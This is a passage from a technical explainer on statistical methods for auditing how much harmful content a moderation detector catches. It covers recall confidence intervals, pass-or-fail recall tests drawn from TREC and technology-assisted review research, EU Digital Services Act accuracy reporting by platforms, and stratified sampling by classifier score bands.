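The method fails when the unflagged sample contains very few harmful messages, because it calculates the uncertainty from the observed rate and puts the same margin on both sides of the estimate. If the auditor finds one harmful unflagged message, the interval runs from 62% to 110%. If the auditor finds none, V₀ is zero and the interval is 100% to 100%.

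A common fix is to add imaginary items to each sample before repeating the calculation. The Laplace version adds one harmful and one benign item, and the Agresti–Coull version adds two of each. Either version removes the absurd result for zero harms, but one imaginary harm in the unflagged sample counts as almost 5,000 real ones. Adding two of each moves the centre of the audit's interval from 60% to 50%.

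Koopman's method, published in 1984, starts from the ratio of the two harm rates, p₀/p₁. It tests possible values of the ratio and keeps those that are statistically compatible with the two samples. The auditor converts each end of the resulting range into recall:

recall = 1 / (1 + (N₀/N₁) × ratio)

A high ratio means low recall, so the upper limit for the ratio gives the lower limit for recall, and vice versa. The resulting interval can be asymmetric, as it should be. However, the method doesn't adjust for samples that cover much of a group, and it doesn't extend easily to more than two groups.

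The remaining methods are Bayesian. They start with a prior, a distribution of plausible harm rates before any labelling, and update it with the labels. A beta distribution is a convenient prior because its two parameters behave like counts of harmful and benign items. Webber recommends setting both to 0.5, which is equivalent to adding half an item of each kind to the counts. A computer then draws many plausible pairs of harm totals and calculates recall for each pair.

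The simpler beta version multiplies each drawn rate by the number of unlabelled items. The recommended beta-binomial version also allows for chance in how many of those items are harmful:

1. Draw a harm rate q₁ from a beta distribution with parameters r₁ + 0.5 and n₁ − r₁ + 0.5.
2. Draw a number u₁ from a binomial distribution with N₁ − n₁ trials and probability q₁. This is a plausible number of harms among the unlabelled flagged items.
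3. Set T₁ = r₁ + u₁, the total number of flagged harms.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with N₀, n₀ and r₀ to get T₀, the total number of missed harms.
5. Calculate T₁ / (T₁ + T₀) and store the result.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 until there are 40,000 results, then sort them.
7. Take the 1,000th and 39,000th results as the ends of the 95% interval.
8. If r₁ = 0, set the lower end to 0. If r₀ = 0, set the upper end to 1.

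If the auditor sampled several groups separately, such as bands of similar detector scores, the program draws a total for each group. Before step 5, it adds these totals into one sum for the flagged groups and another for the unflagged groups. Samples in which each item has its own chance of selection need a more complicated model.

For the audit, the normal and beta-binomial methods compare as follows:

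| Harmful in 2,000 unflagged labels | Estimated recall | Normal interval | Beta-binomial interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 71% to 100% |
| 1 | 86% | 62% to 110% | 56% to 98% |
| 4 | 60% | 37% to 84% | 39% to 82% |

When the sample contains four harmful messages, the two methods give nearly the same interval. But true recall is 60%, and the normal interval lies entirely above that whenever the sample contains fewer than two harmful messages, which happens about 9% of the time. A 95% interval should miss the true value only 5% of the time, counting misses in both directions. The beta-binomial interval misses it in about 4% of samples, when the auditor finds no harmful messages or at least nine.

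### How often the intervals contain the true recall

Webber tested nine variants of these methods on simulated collections, where the true recall is known. In each of three scenarios, the simulation generated 1,000 combinations of collection, search and sample size. It then drew 1,000 samples for each combination and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true recall.

The legal scenario imitates the TREC tasks. Collections range from 500,000 to 50 million documents, of which 0.3% to 11.5% are relevant. Recall averages 33% and precision 48%. The auditor labels 820 retrieved and 3,170 unretrieved documents on average, but some samples are far smaller. Many of the samples of unretrieved documents contain few relevant documents or none.

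| Method | Coverage | Mean width | Typical gap between coverage and 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive binomial | 70% | 0.13 | 40 points |
| Normal | 86% | 0.23 | 20 points |
| Normal, one item of each kind added | 90% | 0.27 | 9 points |
| Normal, two items of each kind added | 83% | 0.24 | 19 points |
| Koopman | 95% | 0.27 | 1 point |
| Beta | 95% | 0.28 | 1 point |
| Beta-binomial, parameters 0.5 | 95% | 0.28 | 1 point |

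The naive and normal intervals are narrower only because they leave out the true value too often. The last column matters as much as the average because it shows how much a method's coverage typically varies between simulated searches. The normal method does well on many searches and very badly on some, and an auditor cannot tell from the sample which kind of search it came from.

Low prevalence causes most of the normal method's problems. In a scenario where 2% to 80% of documents are relevant, its coverage is 94% and its intervals are about as wide as the beta-binomial ones. The better methods differ in the third scenario, which uses collections of at most 10,000 documents and samples of up to half the retrieved documents. There, Koopman's intervals are too wide (97% coverage) and the beta intervals are too narrow (92%), while the beta-binomial coverage stays at 95%.

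For a platform with millions of messages, the choice among those three hardly matters. The prior matters slightly more. Setting both parameters to 1 instead of 0.5 gives equally good coverage, but the intervals tend to be too low. Webber prefers 0.5 because the intervals that miss are split more evenly between too high and too low.

The 95% is an average over many searches and is not guaranteed for each one. If all 2,000 labels on unflagged items are benign, for instance, the rule of three from the first section puts the lower limit on recall in the audit at 67%, below the beta-binomial's 71%. The simulations also assume perfect labels, and they do not directly test the method on harms much rarer than their lowest prevalence of 0.3%.

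### The intervals on real searches

Webber recalculated the intervals for the real TREC results. The four below are ordered by the number of relevant documents in the sample of documents that nobody retrieved. H5 is a search company. The "pooled runs" combine results from a separate task in which teams did not consult the topic authority.

| Search | Relevant in the sample nobody retrieved | Estimated recall | Normal interval | Beta-binomial interval |
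|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5, topic 103 (2008) | 60 of 1,625 | 0.624 | 0.581 to 0.666 | 0.580 to 0.665 |
| Pooled runs, topic 104 (2008) | 6 of 1,250 | 0.345 | 0.143 to 0.548 | 0.185 to 0.577 |
| Waterloo, topic 201 (2009) | 1 of 1,927 | 0.778 | 0.485 to 1.070 | 0.451 to 0.928 |
| Waterloo, topic 203 (2009) | 0 of 2,200 | 0.865 | 0.832 to 0.897 | 0.623 to 0.881 |

The methods agree almost exactly when there are 60 relevant documents. When there is only one, the normal interval for topic 201 includes a recall of 107%, even though the labelled messages already included relevant ones that Waterloo had missed, so its recall had to be below 100%. The organisers had published an interval of 0.482 to 1.000 for this result. Their formula also counted part of the uncertainty twice, as Webber had pointed out to them.

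The result for topic 203 is more misleading because it looks reasonable. The normal interval is only 6.5 points wide because the method assumes that if a sample contains no relevant messages, neither does the whole group of 558,374. A single relevant message in that sample would have represented about 254 in the group and cut estimated recall from 87% to 75%. The beta-binomial interval extends down to 62%.

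None of these intervals allows for wrong labels, which can distort recall estimates even more in a thinly sampled group. The first reviewers of topic 201 marked 72 of the 1,927 unretrieved messages as relevant. Teams could appeal against labels, and after the topic authority ruled on the appeals, only one of the 72 was still marked relevant. Scaling up the original labels in the same way gives Waterloo a recall of about 4%, compared with 78% after the appeals.

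Those 72 do not include the worst reviewer, who marked 64% of one batch of documents as relevant when the other batches averaged 9%. That reviewer may have been looking for documents relevant to any of the seven topics. The organisers discarded the batch, which did not bias the estimate because they had assigned messages to batches at random.

However, appeals did not correct both kinds of labeling error equally. A team had good reason to contest a "relevant" label on a message it had missed, but if all the teams had missed a message, none of them had a reason to contest a "not relevant" label on it. Across the seven topics in 2009, appeals cut the number of relevant messages in the unretrieved samples from 309 to 74. Many of those changes were probably right, since the topic authority made each ruling, but nobody searched as hard for relevant messages wrongly labeled "not relevant".

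Hedin and colleagues report a similar problem in a separate 2009 task on the tobacco documents. For one request, the estimated number of relevant documents in the collection was about 95 using earlier labels but 26,404 using new ones. Most of the increase came from three documents, each representing about 8,000 documents in the estimate. The organisers read all three and found that they appeared to be mislabelled. Participants suggested rechecking such heavily weighted documents before publishing results.

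Labeling errors can distort the 10-million-message audit just as much. If a reader wrongly labeled one in every 1,000 benign messages as harmful, the audit would count about 10,000 extra misses, and its recall estimate would fall from 60% to 50%.

### Dividing labels between flagged and unflagged items

An auditor with a fixed number of labels has to decide how to divide them between retrieved and unretrieved documents. Webber examined this for a search that retrieves 500,000 of 5 million documents, with 5,000 labels in total. Putting about 20% of the labels on retrieved documents and 80% on unretrieved ones gave close to the narrowest recall interval across searches of varying quality. If precision was high and recall low, the split made little difference, because relevant documents were fairly common in both groups. If precision was low and recall high, the intervals were wide, and putting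 more of the labels on unretrieved documents helped.

The normal formula, though too rough for reporting an interval when harms are rare, is good enough for comparing splits. It implies that the recall interval is narrowest when

n₁ / n₀ = √((1 − p₁)/p₁) / √((1 − p₀)/p₀)

The rarer the harms in a group, the more labels the group should get. For the audit, with 75% of flagged and 0.2% of unflagged messages harmful, the best split puts only about 2.5% of the labels on flagged messages. With 2,400 labels, the approximate margins are:

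| Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | Margin on recall | Margin on precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2,340 | ±22 points | ±11 points |
| 480 | 1,920 | ±24 points | ±4 points |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | ±30 points | ±2.5 points |

Webber warns that a 20:80 split makes it hard to estimate precision accurately. With 2,400 labels the effect is small, since the margin on precision is ±4 points instead of the ±2.5 that an even split would give. With 500 labels, only 100 would go to flagged messages, and the margin would be about ±8 points. Moving from 20:80 to the theoretical best split would narrow the margin on recall by only 2 points and nearly triple the margin on precision, so 20:80 is a sensible default for an auditor who needs both figures.

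Adding labels to a small sample also narrows a recall interval less than usual. Four times as many labels normally halve an interval's width, but Webber finds that recall intervals shrink more slowly than this until they are well below 50 percentage points wide.

### Why a small sample can look better

People who test their own detector and publish only a single recall figure have a reason to label fewer messages, which Webber calls a perverse incentive. Every harmful message they find among the unflagged ones lowers the figure, and a smaller sample is more likely to contain none.

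In the audit, 2,000 unflagged labels have only a 2% chance of all being benign. With 200 labels the chance is 67%, and the developer could then report 100% recall for a detector whose true recall is 60%. Otherwise, the estimate from 200 labels would be 38% or lower, which might lead the developer to draw another sample. Even without redrawing, the average estimate is about 62% with 2,000 labels and 78% with 200.

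Publishing the interval removes most of the advantage. If the developer labels 400 flagged messages as before and finds no harm in 200 unflagged ones, the beta-binomial interval runs from 19% to 100%. If the developer finds no harm in 2,000 unflagged ones, it runs from 71% to 100%. A developer who has to report the lower end therefore has a reason to label more messages.

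## Testing whether recall reaches a target

Sometimes an auditor only needs to know whether a detector's recall reaches a target. A company may have promised a regulator that it catches at least 80% of some harm, or it may plan to release a detector only if recall is above that level. The auditor then needs a pass-or-fail test with a small, known chance of passing a detector that falls short. Such a test can require far fewer labels than estimating recall, but many simple versions fail good detectors or pass bad ones too often. The examples here use a harm with a prevalence of 0.2%, so an auditor must label about 500 random items to find one harmful one.

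### Accept-on-zero testing

In an accept-on-zero test, the auditor labels a random sample of unflagged items and passes the detector only if none of them is harmful. The sample has to be large enough that a detector with poor recall would rarely produce a clean one. Dimm works out the size as follows. If ρ is prevalence and R is recall, missed harms make up ρ(1 − R) of the collection. When harm is rare, they make up about the same share of the unflagged items, so the chance that n labels are all benign is about (1 − ρ(1 − R))ⁿ. Setting R to the lowest acceptable recall and the chance to the error that the auditor will tolerate gives

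n ≈ −ln(error) / (ρ × (1 − lowest acceptable recall))

Testing whether recall is at least 70%, with a 2.5% chance of error, takes about 12/ρ labels, where ρ is the prevalence of the harm. Estimating recall to within 5 percentage points takes 400/ρ. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the test takes about 6,000 labels and the estimate takes 200,000.

The test takes little review effort, but it has a high risk of failing a detector that is good enough. By Dimm's formula, a detector with 80% recall passes only 9% of the time, and one with 90% recall passes 29% of the time. Recall has to exceed 94% before a pass is more likely than a fail. The auditor can't just rerun the test after a fail, because each new attempt gives a bad detector another chance to pass.

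If the sample contains one borderline item, the reader's label for it can decide whether the detector passes. The formula also needs the prevalence, which the auditor usually doesn't know. If the true prevalence is half of what the auditor assumed, a detector with 70% recall has a 16% chance of passing instead of 2.5%.

### Dimm's staged test

A larger sample makes it easier for a good detector to pass. Suppose an auditor finds a random sample of 400 harms, as for a recall estimate, and the detector passes if it flagged at least 300 of them. A detector with less than 70% recall has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Requiring 80 out of 100 keeps that chance below the same limit with a quarter of the labels. But a detector with 80% recall almost always passes the larger test and passes the smaller one only about half the time.

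Dimm's solution is to start with a small sample and add to it only if the result is unclear. The auditor compares the number of flagged harms with two limits at each stage. These are the limits for a test centred on 75% recall:

| Harmful items found so far | Fail if the detector flagged | Pass if the detector flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 or fewer | 24 or more |
| 50 | 32 or fewer | 43 or more |
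| 100 | 69 or fewer | 82 or more |
| 200 | 145 or fewer | 156 or more |
| 400 | 300 or fewer | 301 or more |

If the count falls between the limits, the auditor keeps labelling until the next stage. Dimm chose the limits together to control the error over all five stages. A detector with less than 70% recall has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and one with more than 80% has at most a 2.5% chance of failing. A detector with exactly 75% recall passes about half the time, so someone who considers 75% adequate should centre the test on 70% or lower.

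The average number of harmful items that the auditor has to find depends on how far true recall is from the test's centre. The table gives this number for the test centred on 75% and for one centred on 85%, which suits a minimum recall of 80%.

| True recall | Centred on 75% | Centred on 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53 | 29 |
| 70% | 168 | 42 |
| 75% | 272 | 59 |
| 80% | 183 | 104 |
| 85% | 87 | 186 |
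| 90% | 50 | 127 |
| 95% | 34 | 56 |
| 100% | 25 | 25 |

Dimm calculated these figures from the binomial distribution, so they assume random sampling and correct labels. They show that the test needs far fewer than 400 harmful items on average, and they give a detector's owner a reason to aim well above the minimum. Allowing 5% errors instead of 2.5% reduces the number further. When the test is centred on 75% and true recall is 75%, the average falls from 272 harmful items to 180.

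For rare harms, however, even the best case requires many labels. At a prevalence of 0.2%, finding 25 harmful items takes about 12,500 labels, and finding 272 takes 136,000.

The staged test also gives no valid recall estimate. A detector with 85% recall has about a 9% chance of passing the 75% test at the first stage, and when it does, the sample's recall is 96% or 100%. Early passes come disproportionately from lucky samples, so the recall figures are too high on average after an early pass and too low after a fail.

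### The simplest test for a fixed detector

If the detector will not change during the audit, the auditor can test whether its recall exceeds 80% in a single stage. The auditor labels random items from the whole collection until 14 harmful ones turn up, then checks whether the detector flagged all 14. If recall were 80%, the chance of that would be 0.8¹⁴, about 4.4%, and it would be smaller if recall were lower. Flagging all 14 therefore supports a recall above 80% with 95% confidence. Flagging 13 out of 13 would not be enough, because 0.8¹³ is about 5.5%, which is above the 5% limit.

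At a prevalence of 0.2%, finding 14 harms takes about 7,000 labels. The auditor need not know the prevalence in advance, because the number of harms found determines when to stop. The test is close to accept-on-zero, since the detector fails if the sample contains even one missed harm.

The auditor needs a larger sample to allow for some misses. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) gives the sample sizes for 80% recall at 95% confidence. The last two columns of the table below follow from the binomial distribution.

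| Harmful items in sample | Most the detector may miss | Labels at 0.2% prevalence | Chance of passing if recall is 90% | Chance of passing if recall is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 7,000 | 23% | 49% |
| 22 | 1 | 11,000 | 34% | 70% |
| 30 | 2 | 15,000 | 41% | 81% |
| 37 | 3 | 18,500 | 49% | 89% |
| 50 | 5 | 25,000 | 62% | 96% |
| 129 | 18 | 64,500 | 94% | nearly 100% |

Allowing the detector one miss takes 22 harms instead of 14, or about 4,000 more labels, and allowing a second miss takes 30 harms, or about another 4,000 labels. Sizes in between are a poor choice because they require more labels and make the test harder to pass without allowing another miss. With 21 harms the detector still may not miss any, as with 14, and with 29 it may miss only one, as with 22.

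*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) sets out the conditions for this kind of test. The harms used in the test must be a random sample of all harms, so the auditor cannot include harms found only because the detector flagged them. The auditor may decide when to stop labelling based on how many harms have been found, but not on whether the detector caught them. The auditor must also fix the detector and the test before seeing any labels.

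They also prove a lower limit on the number of labels a test needs. Suppose the auditor wants to show that fewer than m harms remain among N₀ unflagged items, wherever those harms might be. A test with 95% confidence that passes a flawless detector at least 95% of the time must label at least about 0.9 × N₀/m unflagged items on average, even if it chooses each item based on the labels so far. Accept-on-zero needs about 3 × N₀/m, so no test with the same guarantee could reduce the number of labels by more than about 70%.

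### The error from repeated looks

It is a mistake to move to a larger sample size in the table after a failed test. Suppose an auditor plans to find 14 harms, discovers that the detector missed one, and continues to 22, where one miss is allowed. A detector with 80% recall then has two chances to pass, and its total chance of passing rises from 4.4% to 7%. If the auditor continues through 30, 37, 44 and 50 after each fail, the chance reaches about 12%. Dimm's staged test also checks the results several times, but it compensates with stricter limits at the early stages.

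The same problem arises when developers keep training a detector and test it after each round. In *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification*, Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues (2013) tested this on 29 topics in an archive of Reuters news stories. They set a target for F1, which combines precision and recall. After each small addition to the training data, they estimated the classifier's performance and how large a final test it would need for a 93% chance of passing. They stopped training the first time the total labelling cost fell within a fixed budget, then ran the final test on fresh labels. Only 79% of the classifiers passed. Estimates vary by chance, and the first one that looks good enough is more likely to be too high than too low.

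The final test was still valid because Bagdouri and colleagues used its labels only once, after training had finished. They recommend this remedy, which lets developers look at their own data as often as they like, provided they set the size of the final test in advance and run it on labels not used in development.

After a failed test, the developers will usually want to read the missed harms and improve the detector. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that the old labels then become development data, and the new version needs a fresh sample. Even the fail result alone gives the developers some information about the test. Repeated testing also raises the chance of a wrong pass, even with fresh labels. If a detector's recall stays at 70% and each test has a 2.5% chance of passing it, ten independent tests have a 22% chance of at least one pass. An auditor who expects several rounds can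 divide the permitted error among them beforehand, or use intervals that stay valid under continuous checking.

### Turning a recall target into a quantile

Lewis and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the test determines when the work ends. In one form of technology-assisted review, people read the top-ranked documents in batches, and the software re-ranks the rest after each batch. The reviewers want to stop once they have found, say, 80% of the relevant documents.

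Before the review starts, other people label a random sample and set aside the relevant documents in it. The review team can then track what share of these known positives it has found. A common rule is to stop as soon as that share reaches 80%. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, note that stopping when an estimate equals the goal would miss the goal half the time if the estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low. With 30 known positives, the rule stops at the 24th, and there is about a 61% chance that true recall is still below 80%. The chance is worse than half because the team always stops just after finding a known positive, when the estimate has just jumped.

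To fix this, Lewis and colleagues number all the documents in the order the review would reach them. Recall reaches 80% when the team has read 80% of the relevant documents, so the position where this happens is the 80% quantile of the relevant documents' positions. In their illustration, this quantile is position 19,072. In a sample of ten relevant documents, the eighth is at position 18,307 and the ninth is at 22,151, so the quantile is probably near them.

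A standard statistical method puts a confidence limit on a quantile using a random sample. The auditor decides beforehand how many of the known positives in the sample the review must find before it ends. With a sample of 30 and a recall target of 80%, the review ends at the 28th. It can stop too early only if at least 28 of the 30 are among the first 80% of relevant documents found, which has a probability of about 4.4%. The team can check its progress as often as it likes, because the stopping point is a fixed count of sampled positives and does not depend on a recall estimate.

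Lewis and colleagues note that the rule also works for choosing a cutoff on a detector's scores. The auditor finds 30 harms by random sampling and lowers the cutoff until the detector flags 28 of them. The required numbers are the same as in the table for a fixed detector, because the binomial calculation is the same. At a prevalence of 0.2%, finding 30 harms takes about 15,000 labels. None of the 30 may be used to train the detector.

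*Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2016) proposed an earlier rule that is a special case. The review continues until it has found all ten known positives, which guarantees 70% recall with 95% confidence. Lewis and colleagues show that nine would be enough for that guarantee. They also warn that when the review has to find every known positive, one labelling mistake can greatly lengthen it. If one of the ten is really irrelevant, the software may rank it near the bottom, and the team will have to read most of the collection to reach it.

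### Why a larger sample can cost less

Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of about 161,000 Reuters stories to measure how sample size affects the total number of stories read, counting both the sample and the review. They chose nine subject categories, from rare to common and from easy to hard for the software, and had the simulated team read 200 stories at a time. For each category and sample size, they drew 100 random samples and applied their rule with a target of 80% recall at 95% confidence.

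In most categories, a larger sample greatly reduced the number of stories that had to be read in the worst of the 100 runs. For one category of medium frequency and difficulty, that number was 14 times as high with 14 known positives as with 30. For a hard category that made up 3% of the stories, the worst run with 14 known positives required reading 152,324 stories, nearly the whole collection. The worst-case number was lowest with 129 known positives, and larger samples also reduced the median.

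With 14 known positives, the team has to find every one, and the last may be far down the ranking. A larger sample lets the team miss some and stop when recall is closer to 80%. Relevant documents become scarcer as a review goes on, so each extra point of recall requires reviewing more documents than the one before.

The exception was stories about Algeria, which made up 0.24% of the collection and took the least work with the smallest sample. Each known positive took about 410 labels to find, and the software found every relevant story within the first 6,400, so overshooting the target added little work. Audits of rare harms also need many labels per positive. At a prevalence of 0.2%, going from 14 known harms to 30 takes about 8,000 more labels, which saves work only if the higher threshold spares moderators more than 8,000 flagged items.

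### Choosing between a test and an interval

A test suits an audit with an agreed recall target and a result that determines a specific action, such as releasing the detector or sending it back. It is most useful when recall is probably far from the target, because a staged test can then finish early.

For a test of fixed size, though, the auditor can report more than a pass or fail from the same sample. Bagdouri and colleagues explain that passing such a test is equivalent to having the lower limit of a one-sided confidence interval above the target. If the detector flags 14 out of 14 harms, the lower limit is 80.7%. If the auditor publishes that limit, readers can see that the sample would pass for a target of 75% but not for one of 85%.

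A "fail" reported alone is especially easy to misread, because it does not show that recall is below the target. A detector with 90% recall fails the 14-harm test 77% of the time. An auditor who reports a fail should also give the counts and an interval for recall.

A pass mark also gives very different detectors the same result. With a target of 70%, recalls of 69% and 20% both fail, while 71% and 99% both pass. Cormack and Grossman suggest measuring the loss as (1 − recall)², so that large shortfalls count much more than small ones. The loss is about 0.10 at 69% recall and 0.64 at 20%. They also propose calculating the loss separately for different kinds of relevant document and weighting the results. Without this breakdown, a detector could flag 95% of mild insults and no credible threats and still pass an 80% test, if threats were a small share of the harms.

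Wrong labels can invalidate a test with so few harms. Suppose a reader wrongly labels one in every 1,000 benign items as harmful. At a prevalence of 0.2%, about a third of the items labelled harmful would really be benign. A good detector would leave nearly all of those unflagged, so even one with perfect recall would almost always fail the 14-harm test. A second reader can quickly check every item labelled harmful, because there are so few. Like the TREC appeals, though, that check leaves out harms wrongly labelled benign, and a detector that misses the same harms may pass when it should fail.

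## Reddit and the Digital Services Act: sampling within bands of classifier score

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services, apart from small firms, to report on their content moderation at least once a year. The report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of any automated tools. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and give the accuracy figures separately for each official EU language. The Act does not define accuracy, and under the usual definition a platform that removed nothing could report close to 100%.

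Wei and colleagues, who built the keyword filter described in the first section, argue that platforms should report precision and recall instead. Estimating recall from a simple random sample takes a lot of human labeling, so they also tested a design that needs less. It groups unflagged items by classifier score and samples each group separately.

### Why "accuracy" can mean precision and recall

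Wei and colleagues base part of their argument on the EU's AI Act, which also requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without defining it. The Act drew on guidelines from an EU expert group. According to a footnote in those guidelines, accuracy may not be the best measure for every application, and alternatives include false positives, false negatives and the F1 score. Wei and colleagues conclude that "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act can likewise mean whichever measure suits the task.

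The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights supports the argument better than a footnote to the guidelines behind a different law does. A platform interferes with freedom of expression when it removes a lawful post, and fails to protect people from discrimination when it leaves up illegal hate speech. Wrong removals lower precision and missed posts lower recall, so the two figures together show how a platform has balanced these rights. The Charter also protects the freedom to run a business, which limits how much labelling a regulator can reasonably demand.

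The Commission has since adopted the same measures, at least by name. In a 2023 draft of its reporting template, it asked only for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". The final version, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), has separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall, and platforms must fill these in for each type of moderation system.

The instructions for those rows contain no formula and no sampling rule. They require platforms to report recall "for automatically removed content", which makes no sense if taken literally, because removed content cannot include what the system missed. Platforms must explain and justify each figure but can choose which items to test. Wei and colleagues had warned about this gap. A platform could test its system on everything visible to users or only on posts that users had reported, and it could count posts that break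 the law or posts that break its own rules.

### What the platforms reported in 2026

The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists the first reports that use the new templates, from February 2026, and a second round from August. The reporting duty extends beyond social media. Anthropic, for example, has completed the templates for its chatbot service, Claude.ai.

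Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the February figures for eight social media platforms. The figures do not show directly how each platform looked for missed content, but they contain a clue. If a platform's accuracy, precision and recall all describe the same set of items, they determine what share of that set was harmful:

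harmful share = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision]

The numerator is errors per item, and the denominator is errors per harmful item. The last column of the table shows the result of this formula for the published figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied harmful share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
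| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Pinterest, X and TikTok report recall above 90%, but their figures imply that most of the items they tested were harmful. Most posts in a random sample would be harmless, so these recall figures probably leave out most of the undetected harmful content. Snapchat's accuracy, precision and recall cannot all come from the same set of items, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of roughly 90% or more, which is higher than the accuracy it reports.

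TikTok's description supports this reading. According to the trade publication Social Media Today, TikTok said that automation acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review and that 97.6% of those decisions were correct. These figures match the recall and precision in its report. TikTok therefore seems to have measured how much of the violating content it found was handled by software alone. A video that both the software and the moderators missed would not lower the reported recall.

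YouTube's recall of 0.15% is far below TikTok's, but it may come from a better test set, in which only about 1% of items were harmful. A system that removed nothing would have matched YouTube's accuracy of 98.9% on that set.

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a former data scientist on Canva's safety team, calls the accuracy information platforms have published under the Act "essentially meaningless". Davy points out that platforms can see all their own content and could pay people to judge a sample of it.

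The language requirement multiplies the number of labels needed to do so. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages, while X covered seven. For an elusion of 0.2%, the simple random sample in the first section needed about 48,000 labels to come within 20% of the true rate. Repeating that sample for 24 languages would take more than a million labels.

### Sampling within score bands

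Sampling each group separately, as the TREC organisers also did, is called stratified sampling. With score bands it works as follows:

1. The auditor trains a separate classifier to predict how likely an item is to be harmful, and runs it on every unflagged item.
2. The auditor sorts the items by score and cuts them into bands.
3. People label a random sample from each band.
4. The auditor multiplies each band's observed rate of harm by that band's share of all unflagged items, then adds up the results.

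Let N be the number of unflagged items, N_h the number in band h, n_h the number labelled in that band, and p_h the share of those labels that are harmful. The estimated elusion is

p = Σ (N_h/N) × p_h

and its variance is

Var(p) = Σ (N_h/N)² × (1 − n_h/N_h) × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h

Multiplying p by N gives the number of missed harms, which goes into the recall formula as before. The variance formula is the standard textbook one for large samples. The appendix to Wei and colleagues' paper squares the factor (1 − n_h/N_h), which makes the variance too small when the labels cover much of a band.

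The classifier's mistakes do not bias the estimate, because its scores only determine which band an item belongs to. Within a band, every item has the same chance of selection, and a person decides whether it is harmful. The band's observed rate of harm is therefore right on average, and so is the weighted total, wherever the band boundaries are set. If the scores were pure noise, every band would have about the same rate of harm, and the auditor would gain nothing over a simple random sample. The estimate is unbiased only if the auditor labels some items from every band. An auditor who skips the lowest band because it looks clean is relying on the classifier's scores and will miss any harms in that band.

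### How to divide the labels

For a fixed total of n labels, the variance is smallest when each band receives labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation:

n_h = n × N_h σ_h / Σ N_k σ_k, where σ_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h))

Statisticians call this the Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman. Larger bands get more labels because an error in their rate affects more items. Bands with rates closer to 50% also get more labels because their samples vary more.

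The audit of 10 million messages shows how much this can save. The detector left 9,960,000 messages unflagged, and 20,000 of them were harmful. Suppose a second classifier sorts the unflagged messages into three bands, with the invented numbers below, and the auditor can label 2,000 of them.

| Band | Messages | Missed harms | Rate | Labels in proportion to size | Neyman labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
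| High scores | 100,000 | 12,000 | 12% | 20 | 271 |
| Middle scores | 900,000 | 6,000 | 0.67% | 181 | 611 |
| Low scores | 8,960,000 | 2,000 | 0.02% | 1,799 | 1,118 |

With 400 labels on flagged messages as before, a simple random sample gives a margin on recall of about ±24 percentage points. Allocating labels to bands in proportion to their size only reduces this to ±23 points. The Neyman allocation reduces it to ±13 points, and a simple random sample would need almost 7,000 labels to match that. When harms are this rare, nearly all the gain from using bands comes from labelling the high-scoring ones more heavily.

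The low band still has too few harms for a normal-approximation interval to be reliable. Its 1,118 labels have a 78% chance of containing no harms, so the ±13-point margin is useful for planning but not for reporting.

The Neyman formula also requires the rate of harm in each band, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. Wei and colleagues therefore start with a pilot, in which people label a fixed number of items in every band. The auditor uses the results to estimate each band's standard deviation and allocate the remaining labels. A band that has already received more than its share gets no more. The auditor adds one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary benign item to each band's pilot results, so that a band with no harmful items in its pilot does not get an estimated standard deviation of zero.

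Reusing the pilot labels in the final estimate makes the audit slightly understate missed harms, and so overstate recall, on average. If a band's pilot finds too few harms by chance, the band gets few further labels and its estimate stays low. If the pilot finds too many, the band gets more labels, which bring the estimate back towards the truth. The auditor can avoid this bias by using the pilot only for planning and by estimating every band's rate from fresh labels.

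### The CivilComments simulation

Wei and colleagues tested these choices on the comments their keyword filter had left up, 4.1% of which were toxic. They hid the existing labels, revealed them only for sampled comments, and calculated how many labels each design needed to estimate the toxic share to within 20% of its true value. An estimate that precise would put the filter's recall between 28.9% and 37.9%.

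The study compared three classifiers for making the bands. One was a simple model that looks only at individual words, and the other two were language models, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT. The practical design used eight bands, each with the same number of comments and 50 pilot labels. The ideal design chose the best cuts and allocation using the true labels, which no real auditor would have.

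| Classifier | Labels, practical design | Labels, ideal design |
|---|---|---|
| None (simple random sample) | 2,247 | – |
| Individual words | 1,242 | 991 |
| DistilBERT | 961 | 628 |
| RoBERTa | 940 | 353 |

Wei and colleagues describe the saving in labels as up to half, but the practical RoBERTa design uses 58% fewer labels than a simple random sample. Even the word-based model uses 45% fewer. The practical design cannot get close to RoBERTa's ideal of 353 labels because the pilot alone uses 400.

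These counts don't include the 100,000 comments used to train the classifier, which people had already labelled. A platform with years of moderation decisions may already have suitable training data. A company auditing a new kind of harm may not, and it would make no sense to label 100,000 items to avoid labelling 1,300.

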